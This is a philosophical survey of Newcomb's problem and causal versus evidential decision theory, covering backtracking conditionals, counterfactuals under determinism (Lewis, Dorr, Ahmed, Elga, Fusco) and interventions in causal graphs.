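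The case is pragmatic because its third step appeals to what the conditionals are for, and both resolutions remain legitimate uses of English. If the predictor is very reliable but not infallible, the agent knows that a match is extremely probable, and the argument still works with "improbable" in place of "impossible".

This argument does not commit Horgan to saying that the woman at the window should walk in the rain. She can see the rain without knowing whether she will go out, so her knowledge of it is act-independent, and she should disregard the possibility of a dry walk. Horgan's rule therefore gives the right result there while still allowing the agent to backtrack in Newcomb's problem. An opponent cannot refute him just by citing everyday cases in which backtracking is foolish.

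The blogger thiagovscoelho objects to the fourth step. He argues that the agent could know that her act will match the forecast only by knowing both what was forecast and what she will do, and that knowledge of what she will do is not act-independent. But people often know that two things match without knowing either. A teacher can be confident that two good students will give the same answer to a sum before she has worked it out or seen their papers. He allows that a law linking the causes of the forecast to the causes of the act might support such knowledge. But he argues that, under such a law, either the agent has nothing to decide, or her deliberation makes a difference and she lacks the knowledge. The second claim needs more argument, because a predictor could be reliable by forecasting how she will deliberate.

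The fifth step is more doubtful. A causalist can agree that the forecast will almost certainly be right and still hold that mismatches are relevant. At most one of the acts will be performed, so comparing them always means considering something that will not happen. If the box is empty, a causalist wants to know what the agent would get by taking it alone, and does not exclude that possibility just because it would make the forecast wrong.

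Horgan returned to the dispute in "Newcomb's Problem: A Stalemate" (1985) and asked whether either side could defend its resolution without taking it for granted. Arguments about what is in the agent's power look promising, since both sides agree that she should choose the best outcome in her power. The two-boxer's argument goes through the possible contents of the opaque box:

- If the million is there, she has the power to get $1,001,000 by taking both boxes and $1,000,000 by taking one, and lacks the power to get the other two sums.
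- If the box is empty, she has the power to get $1,000 by taking both and nothing by taking one, and again lacks the power to get the other sums.
- In either case, the best outcome in her power comes from taking both.

The one-boxer starts from the agent's knowledge:

- The agent knows, without relying on anything about which act she will perform, that she will either take both and get $1,000 or take one and get $1,000,000.
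- She therefore lacks the power to falsify the forecast, although she has the power to perform either act.
- The outcomes in her power are $1,000 by taking both and $1,000,000 by taking one, so she should take one.

Each argument depends on its own account of power. The two-boxer follows the standard reading of "would" and assumes that an outcome is in the agent's power only if one of her acts would produce it given the actual past. The one-boxer argues that because the agent knows the forecast will be right, she cannot make it wrong. We do not normally accept such inferences, since a polite guest may know that she will not insult her host and still have the power to do so. Horgan's restriction to act-independent knowledge excludes the guest, because she knows which act she will perform. But a two-boxer will still reject the inference in Newcomb's problem. Whatever the forecast was, one of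 the available acts would falsify it if the past stayed fixed, and only someone who already lets the past vary will deny that this gives the agent the power to make it wrong.

In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells give another argument for taking both boxes. They reject the principle of causal dominance, on which an agent should not choose an act if another would be better however things beyond her influence turn out. They argue instead from a connection between rational choice, guidance and maximising actual value. This may be a better argument, but it is unlikely to persuade Horgan. If an act's actual value is the value of what would result from it, the two-boxer must still hold the contents of the box fixed to show that taking both has more actual value.

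In later work Horgan called the problem a "deep antinomy of practical reason", in which principles that are each part of rationality conflict. He continued to favour one box but could not show that an agent must disregard mismatches. There may still be a fact about which reading should guide the choice, since one of two people can be right even if neither has an argument that would persuade the other. But Horgan's comparison shows that appealing to power does not give the two-boxer a neutral argument for taking both boxes.

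### Aims and comparisons

Noonan tries to break the stalemate by asking what someone who has decided to take both boxes could be aiming at. His argument depends on a principle he calls RATGEN. Under this principle, an aim that can be stated only with a counterfactual justifies an act only if, together with the agent's beliefs, it generates an aim that can be stated without one and that the act fulfils.

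He illustrates the principle with a businessman who wants to do better than his rival would have done in his place. The businessman can make $900,000 easily, $2 million honestly but with effort, or $3 million dishonestly, and he believes the rival would have made $1 million. His wish to beat the rival therefore gives him the aim of making more than $1 million. That aim rules out the $900,000 deal but gives him no reason to prefer one of the larger deals to the other.

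Noonan thinks that nothing similar is available to the two-boxer. Having decided to take both boxes, she believes that the opaque box is empty and that she would get nothing if she took it alone. So if she wants to get more than she would by taking one box, she aims to get more than nothing. But she cannot deny that she will get more than nothing if she takes one box, because the evidence still connects that act with a million. Deciding to take both does not lower her credence in getting the million conditional on taking one box, though that conditional credence becomes undefined if she is certain that she will take both. The one-boxer, by contrast, can simply say that she aims to get a million.

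Noonan expects a two-boxer to reject RATGEN and reply that getting more than she otherwise would is a sufficient aim. This reply is reasonable. A patient has a good reason to take a drug that adds a year to her life, however long that life is, even if she can describe the benefit only by comparison with not taking it.

But the two-boxer may not need to reject the principle. She wants to get more than she would if she took only the opaque box, and she believes that she would then get exactly what is in it. Together, this wish and belief generate the aim of getting more than the opaque box contains. That aim can be stated without a counterfactual, and only taking both boxes fulfils it. Noonan might object that nobody cares about exceeding the contents of a box for its own sake, but the businessman also wants to exceed $1 million only because of what he believes about his rival. So RATGEN, as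 Noonan states it, does not seem to exclude two-boxing.

### Whether deliberation uses indicatives

Lewis, a two-boxer, thought that counterfactuals persuade two-boxers, while the indicative "if I take one box, I will be a millionaire" impresses one-boxers. One might therefore expect philosophers to favour one box if they think that deliberation uses indicatives.

Keith DeRose's view shows why this is too quick. In 2010 he argued that the conditionals useful in deliberation are indicatives, and he included more than the obvious examples. Consider these two sentences:

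- If the house is not painted, it will soon look quite shabby.
- If the house were not to be painted, it would soon look quite shabby.

Many philosophers would class the sentence with "were" as a counterfactual. DeRose groups both sentences with the indicatives, but thinks that a speaker who uses the one with "were" must also not rely on backtracking grounds. In reply to criticisms from David Barnett, DeRose (2012) maintained that the two kinds of sentence differ in literal content, in ways that matter for deliberation.

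A poker example from Allan Gibbard shows why some such requirement is needed. Pete's accomplice has seen the opponent's cards and signalled them to Pete. The accomplice has not seen Pete's hand, but he knows that Pete will call only if it beats the opponent's. He can therefore sensibly believe "If Pete calls, he will win." But Pete can see that his hand is worse, so he would be foolish to call because of that conditional.

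The same restriction excludes the one-boxer's conditional in Newcomb's problem, because the only ground for thinking that she will get a million if she takes one box is that doing so would indicate an earlier forecast. So with the restriction in place, DeRose's claim that deliberation uses indicatives does not support taking one box. The restriction plays the same role here as the standard reading does for Gibbard and Harper, and it needs the same kind of defence.

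Grammar is unlikely to provide that defence. Barnett objected to DeRose's use of the concept of deliberation to explain what future-directed conditionals mean, and DeRose rejected the charge. But if fitness for deliberation is part of what the "were" form means, people's use of that form is not independent evidence that the restriction is correct.

*Deliberationally useless conditionals* also questions the restriction. It argues that dependence on backtracking grounds is neither necessary nor sufficient for a conditional to mislead a deliberating agent, and looks instead at the inferential link between antecedent and consequent. Andy Egan's example of a button that kills all psychopaths gives some support to the claim that such dependence is not sufficient. Paul would like to live in a world without psychopaths, but he would much rather live with them than die, and he is confident that only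 a psychopath would press the button. "If I press it, I will die" rests on an inference from the act to what Paul is already like, yet most people think he should heed it. Some causalists reply that as Paul comes to expect to press the button, he should become more confident that he is a psychopath, and that under their theory this already counts against pressing. If that reply works, Paul can heed the warning without choosing by a backtracking conditional.

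### Counterfactuals without causation

The disputes so far concern which conditionals to use. In *Counterfactual Decision Theory*, Hedden (2022) asks whether a theory that uses them should be called causal. He holds that an agent should evaluate an act by which outcomes would likely obtain if she performed it. Philosophers have usually treated this view as a version of causal decision theory, but Hedden thinks it is a different and better theory, because what an act causes can differ from what counterfactually depends on it in cases of overdetermination, constitution and determinism.

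In Hedden's case of overdetermination, you want a window broken and do not care how. Someone else has already thrown a rock that will break it. If you throw yours, which takes some effort, it will knock the other rock aside and break the window. Your throw would cause a good outcome, but you have no reason to throw because the window would break anyway. Hedden concludes that causing good outcomes is the wrong guide to choice.

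Gallow replies that the word "cause" covers two relations. Token causation relates particular events, such as a throw and a breaking, and matters for responsibility. Causal influence concerns whether one thing makes a difference to another. If you throw, your throw is a token cause of the breaking, but whether you throw has no influence on whether the window breaks. Causalists' formulas use influence, although causalists have sometimes written as if token causes were what mattered. Hedden acknowledges that every existing version of CDT gives the right verdict about the window.

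Constitution raises a different worry. Suppose that before dinner you can go for a walk or sit at home, and that you enjoy walks for their own sake. Dinner will end with cake or jello, whichever is already prepared. Going for a walk does not cause itself, so a theory that counted only the effects of acts would ignore the pleasure of walking. Gallow shows that Lewis's formula does not ignore it, because V(A and K) is the value of the act together with the hypothesis. Suppose that cake and jello are equally likely, and that the values are these:

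| | Cake | Jello |
|---|---|---|
| Go for a walk | 4 | 2 |
| Sit at home | 2 | 0 |

Walking has an expected utility of 0.5·4 + 0.5·2 = 3, and sitting at home has 0.5·2 + 0.5·0 = 1. You should go for the walk, as Hedden thinks.

His remaining case is harder because the counterfactuals themselves are in dispute. An agent who is almost certain that the laws of nature are deterministic must take either bet A or bet B on P, where P is the proposition that the initial state of the universe and the laws entail that she takes bet A. Bet A wins her $1 if P is true and costs her $10 if P is false. Bet B wins her $10 if P is true and costs her $1 if P is false, but she cannot take B and win, because if P is true, she takes A.

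Hedden argues that CDT wrongly forbids bet A on the grounds that the initial state and the laws are beyond the agent's control and bet B pays more whether the proposition is true or false. Gallow answers that B cannot pay more in a case that is impossible. He also points out that something can be within a person's control even if its parts are not. In an example from quantum mechanics, an agent chooses how to entangle two photons before they reach a filter. Each photon has a 50% chance of passing whatever she chooses, but the chance that both pass is 41% on one choice and 9% on the other.

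Which bet an agent should take then depends on the counterfactuals. If the initial state would have been slightly different had she chosen differently, bet A would win her $1 and B would lose her $1, so she should take A. If a small miracle would have occurred instead, then an agent who in fact takes B would have lost $10 on A, because the laws and the initial state would not have entailed her taking A. In that case, A's expected utility is 11p − 10, where p is her credence that she will take A, and B's is −1, so A is better only if p is above 9/11. This advice is strange, but Gallow notes that Hedden's theory also implies it given the same counterfactuals.

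Gallow concludes that counterfactual decision theory is the most popular version of CDT. Stalnaker, Gibbard and Harper, Lewis, Sobel and Joyce all stated their theories counterfactually, and Skyrms accepted a counterfactual version of his. Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, likewise call a counterfactual model of deliberation characteristic of CDT. Hedden suspects that if it is indeterminate what outcome an act would have, the chances may be indeterminate too, and Lewis's formula would then need revision. This disagreement is about how much is determinate, though, and several causalists share Hedden's doubt.

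The exchange does not settle whether counterfactuals or causal facts are basic. On Lewis's account, event B depends causally on a distinct event A if B's chance would have been higher with A than without it. This is not circular, because he ranks possible worlds without appealing to causation. For Gallow, the relevant readings of "had you chosen differently" hold fixed whatever is causally independent of the choice. This guarantees that the counterfactuals match the agent's influence, but they cannot then be used to explain what influence is, because the reading was selected using causal facts. Both philosophers can accept the same formula and the same advice about the boxes, so agreement about what to choose is no evidence that either counterfactuals or causal facts are basic.

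In the case of Morgenbesser's coin, influence seems to decide what we hold fixed, which is a reason to start from causation. The trouble over English conditionals is another. Dorst argues that followers of Gibbard and Harper must either move closer to EDT or give up the counterfactual formulation, and a causalist who takes influence as basic can give it up without changing her choices. Skyrms shows how by making the probability of "if I did A, C would happen" equal to the chance the agent expects C to have, given that she does A and given the factors outside her influence. Such an agent needs to know about influence and chance, but no further facts about what would have happened. She still has to give Horgan a reason to decide by influence when act-independent knowledge supports a different choice, and Huw Price doubts that causalists can give one if causal facts have nothing to do with deliberation.

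## What would have been different if a determined agent had chosen otherwise

An agent who decides by considering the effects of her choice holds fixed whatever that choice cannot affect, and the distant past and the laws of nature seem to be the clearest examples. If the laws are deterministic, however, she cannot hold both fixed while supposing that she does something she will not in fact do.

Dorr (2016), in *Against Counterfactual Miracles*, explains why with the example of a blink. Suppose that the laws, together with the complete history of the world up to some early time, entail everything that happens later. Suppose also that you did not blink while reading the last sentence. The following claims all seem true:

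- If you had blinked, the distant past would have been exactly as it was.
- If you had blinked, the actual laws of nature would still have been true.
- If some things would have been true had you blinked, and together they entail something else, that would have been true as well.

But the distant past and the laws entail that you did not blink. If both would have been the same had you blinked, then you would have both blinked and not blinked, so even this modest supposition leads to a contradiction.

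Someone who thinks that determinism rules out free choice might accept this result. Dorr replies that we have no trouble saying how many dominoes would fall if we pushed one, and that we reason in much the same way whether or not the laws are deterministic. As Gallow points out, accepting the result would also mean that every act has the same utility in causal decision theory, so no choice could be irrational.

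Closure, the principle about entailment, has apparent exceptions. It is arguably impossible for Dorr to be a poached egg, and an impossible proposition entails everything. Closure then implies that if he had been a poached egg, he would have been a normal human being, which is odd. But blinking is possible, and the argument combines only two premises, one about the past and one about the laws, so it needs closure only for possible antecedents and finitely many premises. This restricted principle is much harder to deny.

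If we keep closure, we have to give up either the claim about the laws or the claim about the past. If we give up the claim about the past, the past must differ all the way back, as in Lewis's example of a world where Nixon presses the button without a miracle.

### A small miracle or a different past

Lewis gives up the claim that the laws would have been the same. On his account, the past would have been the same until shortly before the blink, when a small miracle would have occurred. This suits most decision problems, including Newcomb's, because the forecast would have been the same. The drawback is that some actual law would have been false if the agent had chosen differently. Gallow remarks that a reader's decision not to read his paper would then have had "profound implications for our best theories of fundamental physics".

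In *Against Counterfactual Miracles*, Dorr argues that if a determined agent had acted otherwise, history would have been different all the way back, but typically only very slightly until shortly before the act. For example, a few particles might have been in slightly different positions in the early universe, with no visible consequence for billions of years until you blinked. Dorr can therefore still say that Caesar would have crossed the Rubicon if you had blinked, but not that the early universe would have been in exactly the same state, even though nobody thinks that blinking affects the early universe.

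The two accounts give the same answer in nearly all practical cases. A dry match would light if you struck it, whether the striking began with a tiny miracle or with a tiny difference in the remote past. The philosopher Arif Ahmed designed bets where the difference between the accounts matters, because the payoffs depend on the past or the laws of nature.

### Suzie's bet on the past

In Ahmed's *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Suzie believes that she is free to raise or lower her hand and that the past and the laws determine which she will do. She accepts Bet 1 by raising it and Bet 2 by lowering it. Both bets are on the proposition P that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the laws of the actual world, determines that she lowers her hand.

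| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 (raise hand) | $10 | −$1 |
| Bet 2 (lower hand) | $1 | −$10 |

On Lewis's account, the state of the world in 10 million BC would have been the same whichever bet she took. That state alone settles whether P is true, because P refers to the actual laws even when we consider a world that breaks them. Suzie's credence that P would be true is therefore the same for both acts. If we call it p and count each dollar as one unit of utility, the formula of Gibbard and Harper gives:

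U(Bet 1) = 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1

U(Bet 2) = p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10

Bet 1 is better by $9 for every value of p. But if Suzie takes Bet 1, then the past and the laws determined that she would raise her hand, so P is false and she loses $1. If she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1. She knows this before she chooses. Ahmed concludes that causal decision theory is false, because under it she should take a bet she is certain to lose.

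When told that their choice leaves them poorer, two-boxers reply that they had no control over what was in the box. Suzie's case is harder for them because a two-boxer can hope that the predictor has made a rare mistake, but Suzie could win the $10 only if her act broke a law of nature, and she is certain that it won't. The argument that Bet 1 is better whatever the past was relies on payoffs that she knows she cannot get.

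The blog post *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)* observes that causal decision theory with Dorr's counterfactuals avoids this result. As in Hedden's similar case, the past would have fitted whichever act she chose, so Bet 1 has a utility of −1 and Bet 2 a utility of 1. The post also reports Ahmed's objection that such a theory appeals to a kind of counterfactual dependence that is not causal. In *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Ahmed concludes that people should think of a decision as a choice between roads that were separate all along, that is, between worlds with different pasts, rather than as a fork in a road.

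Gallow adapts Ahmed's bets to make trouble for Dorr's account as well. Suppose that an agent is certain that the laws are deterministic and that the initial conditions of the universe were c, where c is an exact description. She has to choose one of these bets:

| | Initial conditions were c | Initial conditions were not c |
|---|---|---|
| The $10 bet | $10 | $0 |
| The $11 bet | $1 | $11 |

She should surely take the $10 bet. Suppose she does, and wins $10. By Dorr's counterfactuals, if she had taken the $11 bet, the initial conditions would have been different and she would have got $11. Now suppose she takes the $11 bet and wins $1. If she had taken the $10 bet, the initial conditions would again have been different, and she would have got nothing. The $11 bet therefore looks better by $1 whichever she takes, and the theory recommends it, although she is certain that it will pay $9 less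 than the $10 bet.

Dorr can reply that nobody will ever face this choice. The agent would need to be certain of a description of the early universe so exact that the slightest difference would make it false. Our judgments about such a person may be unreliable. The reply is reasonable, but Lewis's defenders can make a similar one about Suzie.

### Elga's challenge

Lewis's account leads to the wrong choice when the same two bets depend on whether a miracle ever occurs. The agent is certain that there are no miracles. The $10 bet now pays $10 if there are none and nothing if there is one, while the $11 bet pays $1 if there are none and $11 if there is one. On Lewis's account, whichever bet she takes, a miracle would have occurred if she had taken the other, so the $11 bet again comes out $1 ahead.

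Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, proves that no theory in a large class can avoid all these results, whatever its account of supposing. Each theory in the class values an act by its expected value on the supposition that the agent performs it, and uses a single rule for supposing, which takes the agent's probabilities and returns new ones on which the act is certain. The class includes EDT and the theories of Gibbard and Harper, Lewis, Skyrms and Joyce.

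Elga describes two problems in which the same agent has the same probabilities. Let D be the proposition that certain deterministic regularities are exceptionless laws, and suppose she thinks D is more likely true than false. In one problem, a bet on the laws, she endorses D by raising her hand and denies it by keeping her hand down, and she cares only about being right. It seems obvious that she should raise her hand.

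In the other problem, H is the proposition that the state of the world at the first moment of 1900, together with D, entails that she raises her hand. She gets a million if H is true, whatever she does, and a further thousand if she keeps her hand down. This is a Newcomb problem in which the state of the world in 1900 replaces the forecast. A causalist should keep her hand down, since she cannot influence that state and gains a thousand whether or not H is true.

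The probabilities of the combinations of D and H, on the supposition of each act, show why no single rule gives both answers. Given D, H must be true if she raises her hand and false if she keeps it down. So the combination of D and not-H has probability zero on the supposition that she raises her hand, and the combination of D and H has probability zero on the supposition that she keeps it down.

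| Supposing that she | D and H | D and not H | Not D, and H | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| raises her hand | a | 0 | b | c |
| keeps it down | 0 | e | d | f |

Raising her hand is better in the bet on the laws only if she is more likely to endorse a truth by raising it than to deny a falsehood by keeping it down:

a > d + f

In the Newcomb problem, keeping her hand down must be better even if the million is enormous compared with the thousand. This requires H to be at least as probable on the supposition that she keeps her hand down as on the supposition that she raises it:

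d ≥ a + b

None of these numbers is negative, so a > d + f implies a > d, and d ≥ a + b implies d ≥ a. No rule for supposing can satisfy both inequalities. EDT and a theory that uses Dorr's counterfactuals have to give up the causalist's answer to the Newcomb problem, while a theory that uses Lewis's has to give up the obvious answer to the bet on the laws.

Elga also shows that an agent's credences in D and in H can both stay the same whichever act she supposes only if her credence in D is at most one half. The causalist's rule is to hold fixed everything the agent cannot influence, so an agent who thinks determinism of this kind more likely true than false cannot follow it in these cases.

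### Holding the past and the laws fixed separately

Gallow responds by giving up closure. He holds that if the agent had chosen differently, no law would have been broken and the initial conditions would have been the same. On his account, a counterfactual is true if a correct causal model supports it, and a correct model may contain only variables that can take their values independently of one another. One model can include her choice and whether a miracle occurs, and another can include her choice and the initial conditions. Her choice doesn't influence the other variable in either model, so that variable keeps its actual value. But no correct model can include all three, because the initial conditions and the absence of miracles together fix her choice. The contradiction therefore can't be derived in any correct model.

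With these counterfactuals, causal decision theory recommends the $10 bet both on the initial conditions and on miracles. Elga's proof also does not apply to it, because the proof assumes that one set of probabilities covers every combination of D and H. Wolfgang Schwarz's blog post *Decision-making under determinism* gives a reason to think closure causes the problem, since the facts outside an agent's causal control are not closed under logical consequence. Gallow's pair of photons is an example, because the agent can influence the chance that both pass the filter but not either photon's individual chance of passing.

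One drawback of Gallow's theory is that it gives no advice about a bet on the conjunction that there are no miracles and the initial conditions were c, because no correct model contains everything this bet depends on. Suppose someone takes the $11 bet on this conjunction and wins $1. Gallow is tempted to say both that she lost $9 by not taking the other bet and that she gained $1, and he thinks there is no clear answer. His theory also doesn't obviously help Suzie. If the state of the world in 10 million BC would have been the same whatever she did, Bet 1 still has the higher utility, and she still loses a dollar by taking it.

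Williamson and Sandgren also want the agent to hold the laws fixed. In *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, they blame the standard semantics, on which the truth of deterministic laws is "modally fragile", meaning that the laws would have been different if anyone had acted differently. One of their remedies adds impossible worlds, in which the agent acts differently even though the actual past and laws hold. The zeros in Elga's table no longer follow, because they relied on there being no such worlds.

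Their other remedy is to describe the bet with rigid designators, expressions that refer to the same thing in every possible world. Ahmed's phrase "the laws of the actual world" is an example. A miracle in another world does not change what the actual laws are, so a bet about the actual laws can have the same result whatever the agent supposes. But if a proposition is just a set of possible worlds, as decision theorists usually assume, a truth about the actual world holds in every possible world, and it is hard to see how the agent could be uncertain of it. Elga comments that both remedies give up fairly fundamental assumptions and need new foundations.

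### Excluding what the laws rule out

Another way to help Suzie is to have her ignore payoffs that she could get only by breaking a law. As Elga describes it, Sandgren and Williamson's earlier paper, *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, excludes any combination of an act and a dependency hypothesis that is inconsistent with the laws. Suzie then disregards the $10 she would win by raising her hand when the past had determined that she would lower it, and the $10 she would lose in the opposite case. This leaves her with a loss of $1 on Bet 1 and a gain of $1 on Bet 2, so she should take Bet 2.

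This resembles Horgan's argument for taking one box, on which the agent should disregard possibilities where the forecast is wrong. Sandgren and Williamson can say that a wrong forecast is usually just improbable, whereas Suzie could get $10 only if a law of nature were violated, so they can still favor taking both boxes in most Newcomb problems. In Elga's version, though, the laws exclude the combinations that make keeping her hand down look better, so Sandgren and Williamson have to give up the argument that keeping it down is better whether or not H is true. They also did not intend the rule to handle the bet on the laws by itself, and they rely on proposals like those in their later paper for that.

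Boris Kment proposes, in Elga's rough statement, working out the utility of each act by assuming that the act is compatible with every truth the agent cannot causally influence. Suzie cannot influence the past or the laws. If raising her hand is compatible with them, they determined that she would raise it, so P is false and Bet 1 loses $1. By the same reasoning, Bet 2 wins $1.

Kment wants a theory that gives the right results both in Newcomb's problem and in Ahmed's cases. On the rough statement, however, it is unclear how a convinced determinist could still take both boxes. If she assumes that taking both is compatible with the past and the laws, her determinism implies that the past and the laws determined her to do so. That is strong evidence that the predictor foresaw her choice and left the opaque box empty. Kment would need a way to exclude this evidence from the calculation while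 letting Suzie use hers.

James Joyce denies that causalists' arguments apply to decisions like Suzie's. According to *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* (Fusco 2023), his reason is that if a deterministic theory like D is true, one of the agent's apparent options is impossible for her, although she does not know which. He concludes that she can consider only the cases in which D is false. This saves causal decision theory from the counterexample, but an agent who is almost certain of D then has to base her decision on what happens if she is wrong.

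### Letting the agent's credences change

Fusco accepts Elga's algebra but questions its relevance. Elga's proof uses a single set of probabilities to compare two problems. Fusco argues that an agent's probabilities may change during deliberation, because the agent's inclination to act is evidence.

In Fusco's example, a woman in Hoboken, New Jersey, can stay at home or take a free bus to Secaucus. A very reliable predictor has left her $10 in Hoboken if it predicted she would stay, or $15 in Secaucus if it predicted she would go. She starts out 75% confident that it predicted she would stay, so staying has an expected value of 0.75·10 = $7.50 and going has an expected value of 0.25·15 = $3.75. As she comes to expect that she will stay, she grows more confident that the money is in Hoboken, which raises the expected value of staying further.

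Now suppose she faces a different problem with the same initial credences. A predictor has put $20 in her bank account if the forecast was that she would stay, and $5 is waiting for her in Secaucus. Going is better by $5 whatever the forecast was, so she leans towards going and grows more confident that the forecast was Secaucus. Her final credences differ between the two problems, so she can make both choices from the same initial credences even though no single set of credences would support both.

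Fusco treats the laws in Elga's cases as a predictor. In the bet on the laws, the agent moves towards raising her hand and becomes more confident of H. In the Newcomb problem, she moves towards keeping it down and becomes less confident of H. To defend both verdicts this way, Fusco gives up the idea that an agent's initial credences determine what she should do. Her version of the theory also allows more than one answer in some cases. The woman in Hoboken may take the bus for the $15, since by the time she arrives she will be confident that the money is in Secaucus.

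But New Jersey differs from Elga's cases in an important way. The woman can suppose that she goes to Secaucus although the forecast was Hoboken, so she can hold the forecast fixed while varying her act. Elga's agent cannot suppose that she keeps her hand down while D and H are both true, which is why Fusco accepts the zeros in Elga's table. Fusco also holds that in the Newcomb problem, keeping the hand down is better whatever the agent's credences about her own act, including those she has once she has decided to raise her hand in the bet on the laws. With those credences, raising her hand would have to be better in the bet and keeping it down better in the Newcomb problem, but Elga's proof rules this out for any credences. Fusco therefore seems to need a different rule for supposing in each problem.

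She prefers not to say whether the past or the laws would have been different, and argues that an agent can decide without knowing which. This is true in the New Jersey case, where the payoffs depend only on the forecast, but in Elga's problems the payoffs depend on the past and the laws themselves.

### Whether there is a fact to find

Deterministic laws do not by themselves settle what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. They determine what follows from any complete state of the world, and the actual state leads to the act she performs. To suppose a different act, she has to start from another state or allow an exception to the laws, and the laws do not determine which.

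A realist can say that one of these theories is correct even though philosophers have not yet established which. The natural claims contradict one another, so at least one is false, even if nobody can tell which. Elga mentions theories based on statistical mechanics that hold the laws fixed and let the past vary. If physics supported these theories strongly enough, Dorr would have a better case than Lewis.

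A realist has difficulty saying what evidence would decide the matter. Lewis and Dorr could agree about every law and every event in the actual world, and their theories give the same answers about matches and dominoes. Our judgments about strange bets do not decide it either, because Elga proved that every rule for supposing conflicts with some judgment that seemed secure. A realist can discount the judgments she finds less reliable, as Dorr does, but then she needs a reason to trust the ones she keeps.

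Usage gives the conventionalist some support. Dorr admits that it sounds true to say that if you had blinked, the past would have to have been different all the way back, and equally true to say that a miracle would have to have occurred. He thinks that each sentence tends to create a context in which it is true, but argues that in ordinary contexts it is true to say that the past would have been different. Holguín and Teitel argue in *On the plurality of counterfactuals* that the whole debate over miracles ignores how much counterfactuals depend on context. If they are right, Lewis and Dorr may each be describing a legitimate way of speaking.

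This makes it plausible that the meaning of "would" does not settle the question. It does not show that a convention settles it, since people have never needed to agree about what the early universe would have been like if someone had blinked. A convention would not help Suzie either, because she would lose a dollar on Bet 1 and win one on Bet 2 whatever her community decided to mean by "would".

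A conventionalist could instead recommend different ways of supposing for different purposes. Elga considers a theory on which the agent holds the laws fixed when betting on the laws and the past fixed when facing the Newcomb problem. This gives the intuitive answer in both cases, but he notes that it is not obvious how to extend the theory to a choice that combines them.

Fusco describes such a choice. The agent wins a prize for raising her hand if D is true. She gets $1,000 for keeping it down, plus the prize if D is false. Either way, she gets a million if H is true. Fusco thinks the agent's choice should depend on how much the prize is worth to her, which seems sensible if the agent is nearly certain of D. If the prize is $2,000, she has a good reason to raise her hand, and if it is $100, she should keep her hand down.

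An agent who holds the past fixed will keep her hand down however large the prize is. She reasons that if the past had led her to raise her hand, keeping it down would have made D false, and she would have won the prize anyway, along with the $1,000. An agent who holds the laws fixed will raise her hand however small the prize is, because H would then be true and she would get the prize. Neither agent's choice depends on whether the prize is worth more than $1,000.

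## Causal models and chances as the facts behind the conditional

A realist needs something in the world to determine which facts an agent should hold fixed when she supposes that she acts differently. Causal structure is an obvious candidate, as the example of Morgenbesser's coin suggested. Many philosophers have given up Lewis's aim of analysing causation in terms of counterfactuals. They take causal relations as given and use them to say when a counterfactual is true. Others start from objective chances, which physics already uses.

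### Cutting the arrows into an event

The computer scientist Judea Pearl and the philosophers Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines developed the usual tools for reasoning with causal structure. Stern (2016), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs*, explains them with Pearl's example of a firing squad. If a court orders an execution, a captain signals to two executioners. Each fires if and only if the captain signals, and either shot would kill the prisoner.

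A structural causal model of this case has five variables: U for the court's order, C for the captain's signal, X and Y for the two shots, and D for the prisoner's death. Each has the value 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Four equations give the effects on the left and their causes on the right:

- C = U
- X = C
- Y = C
- D = max{X, Y}

Suppose the court gives the order, so that every variable has the value 1. To find out whether the prisoner would have died if the first executioner had not fired, we intervene on X:

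1. Delete the equation X = C, which cuts the arrow from the signal to the first shot.
2. Set X to 0.
3. Leave the other equations alone and recompute. U, C and Y are still 1, so D = max{0, 1} = 1.

The prisoner would still have died. Deleting the equation X = C blocks the backtracking inference that if the first executioner had held his fire, there must have been no signal, so the second would not have fired either and the prisoner would have lived.

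An intervention plays much the same role as Lewis's small miracle, but it doesn't require ranking miracles against matches of particular fact. The two approaches are also close mathematically. Huber shows in *Intervening is Imaging is Conditioning* that in causal models without loops, the probabilities after an intervention are the same as those given by imaging, a way of supposing A that moves each world's probability to the closest A-world or worlds.

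But the philosopher Rachel Briggs showed in 2012 that they disagree when one conditional contains another. Consider "if the first executioner had fired, then if the captain had not signalled, the prisoner would have died". We set X to 1, which deletes X = C, and then set C to 0. The first executioner still fires, so the whole conditional is true. He did in fact fire, so it seems to follow that if the captain had not signalled, the prisoner would have died. But this is false in the original model, where nobody fires without a signal. The results differ because setting X to 1 deletes X = C even though X is already 1. In Stalnaker's and Lewis's theories the inference is valid, because every world is among the worlds closest to itself. Stern keeps the causal models and revises the general theory of conditionals. An agent comparing acts can usually do without nested conditionals, so the problem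 matters more for semantics than for choice.

It is less clear what the equations describe. D = max{X, Y} seems to mean that the prisoner would die if someone made either executioner fire, which is another counterfactual. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this worry to Goodman's problem. A realist can answer that the equations describe causal dependence, which is a basic feature of the world. This answer provides facts that make ordinary counterfactuals true, but it does not explain those facts in terms that a sceptic about all such dependence would accept.

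### Where to intervene

Schwarz's *Interventionist decision theory without interventions* sets out a natural causal model of Newcomb's problem. The agent's disposition to take one box or both causes her choice and the predictor's forecast, which together determine what she gets. Suppose that her disposition fully determines her choice, and that the predictor reads the disposition correctly 99% of the time.

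If we intervene on the choice, we cut the arrow to it from the disposition. An agent who thinks she is equally likely to have either disposition then has a credence of 0.5·0.99 + 0.5·0.01 = 0.5 that the million is there, whichever choice we set. If we intervene on the disposition instead, the arrows from it stay in place, so both the choice and the forecast change with it.

| | Value of one box | Value of both boxes |
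|---|---|---|
| Intervene on the choice | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| Intervene on the disposition | $990,000 | $11,000 |

The figures for the disposition are the same as on the backtracking reading, but here the one-boxer reasons forwards from the disposition rather than from an effect back to its cause.

In her LessWrong post *Decision theory*, Anna Salamon uses this flexibility to argue that Pearl's method does not by itself determine what an agent should do. A programmer who builds an agent that reasons with causal models still has to decide which variable the agent treats as its choice. The agent takes both boxes if that variable is its action, but only one if the variable is its "innards", the physical circuitry between its senses and its actions, because different innards would have led the predictor to a different forecast. The variable could also be the output of the algorithm the agent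 runs.

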